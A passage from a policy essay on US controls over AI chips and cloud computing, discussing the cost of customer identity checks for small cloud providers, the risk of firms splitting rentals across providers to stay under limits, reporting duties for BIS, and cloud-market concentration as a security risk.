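Most of the evidence on checks for AI chips consists of complaints like this one. There is more detailed evidence from European privacy law on how such costs affect competition. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Much of the overall change had faded by the end of that year, so the damage may be temporary, but a neocloud with large debts might not survive even a brief loss of customers.

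Governments could lower the cost of customer checks without weakening them. If BIS or a body it approved traced a customer's ownership once and shared the result, every provider could use it. A small provider would then mainly have to watch for suspicious behaviour on its own systems.

More competition among cloud providers can also make the controls harder to enforce. A Chinese company can already stay under the remote access rule's limit by splitting its contracts among providers. With thirty unconnected providers to choose from instead of three, it could rent ten times as many chips this way, and BIS would have to notice the pattern across thirty sets of records.

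A small number of large cloud providers helps BIS only if they tell it what their customers are doing, and the major American providers wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese companies. A duty to report large rentals would give BIS that information whether there were three providers or thirty. Separating cloud businesses from AI development wouldn't add cloud providers for BIS to watch. If Amazon sold its AI models, for example, its cloud would still be one company.

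Concentration in the cloud market is itself a security risk. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that an attack or a mistake at one large cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications, and that customers can't quickly restart them elsewhere because different companies' clouds don't work well together. Rules that make switching easier would therefore improve competition and resilience. Ramzanali's draft law combines such rules with mandatory identity checks and limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, so that new cloud companies would have to meet the same security standards as the hyperscalers.
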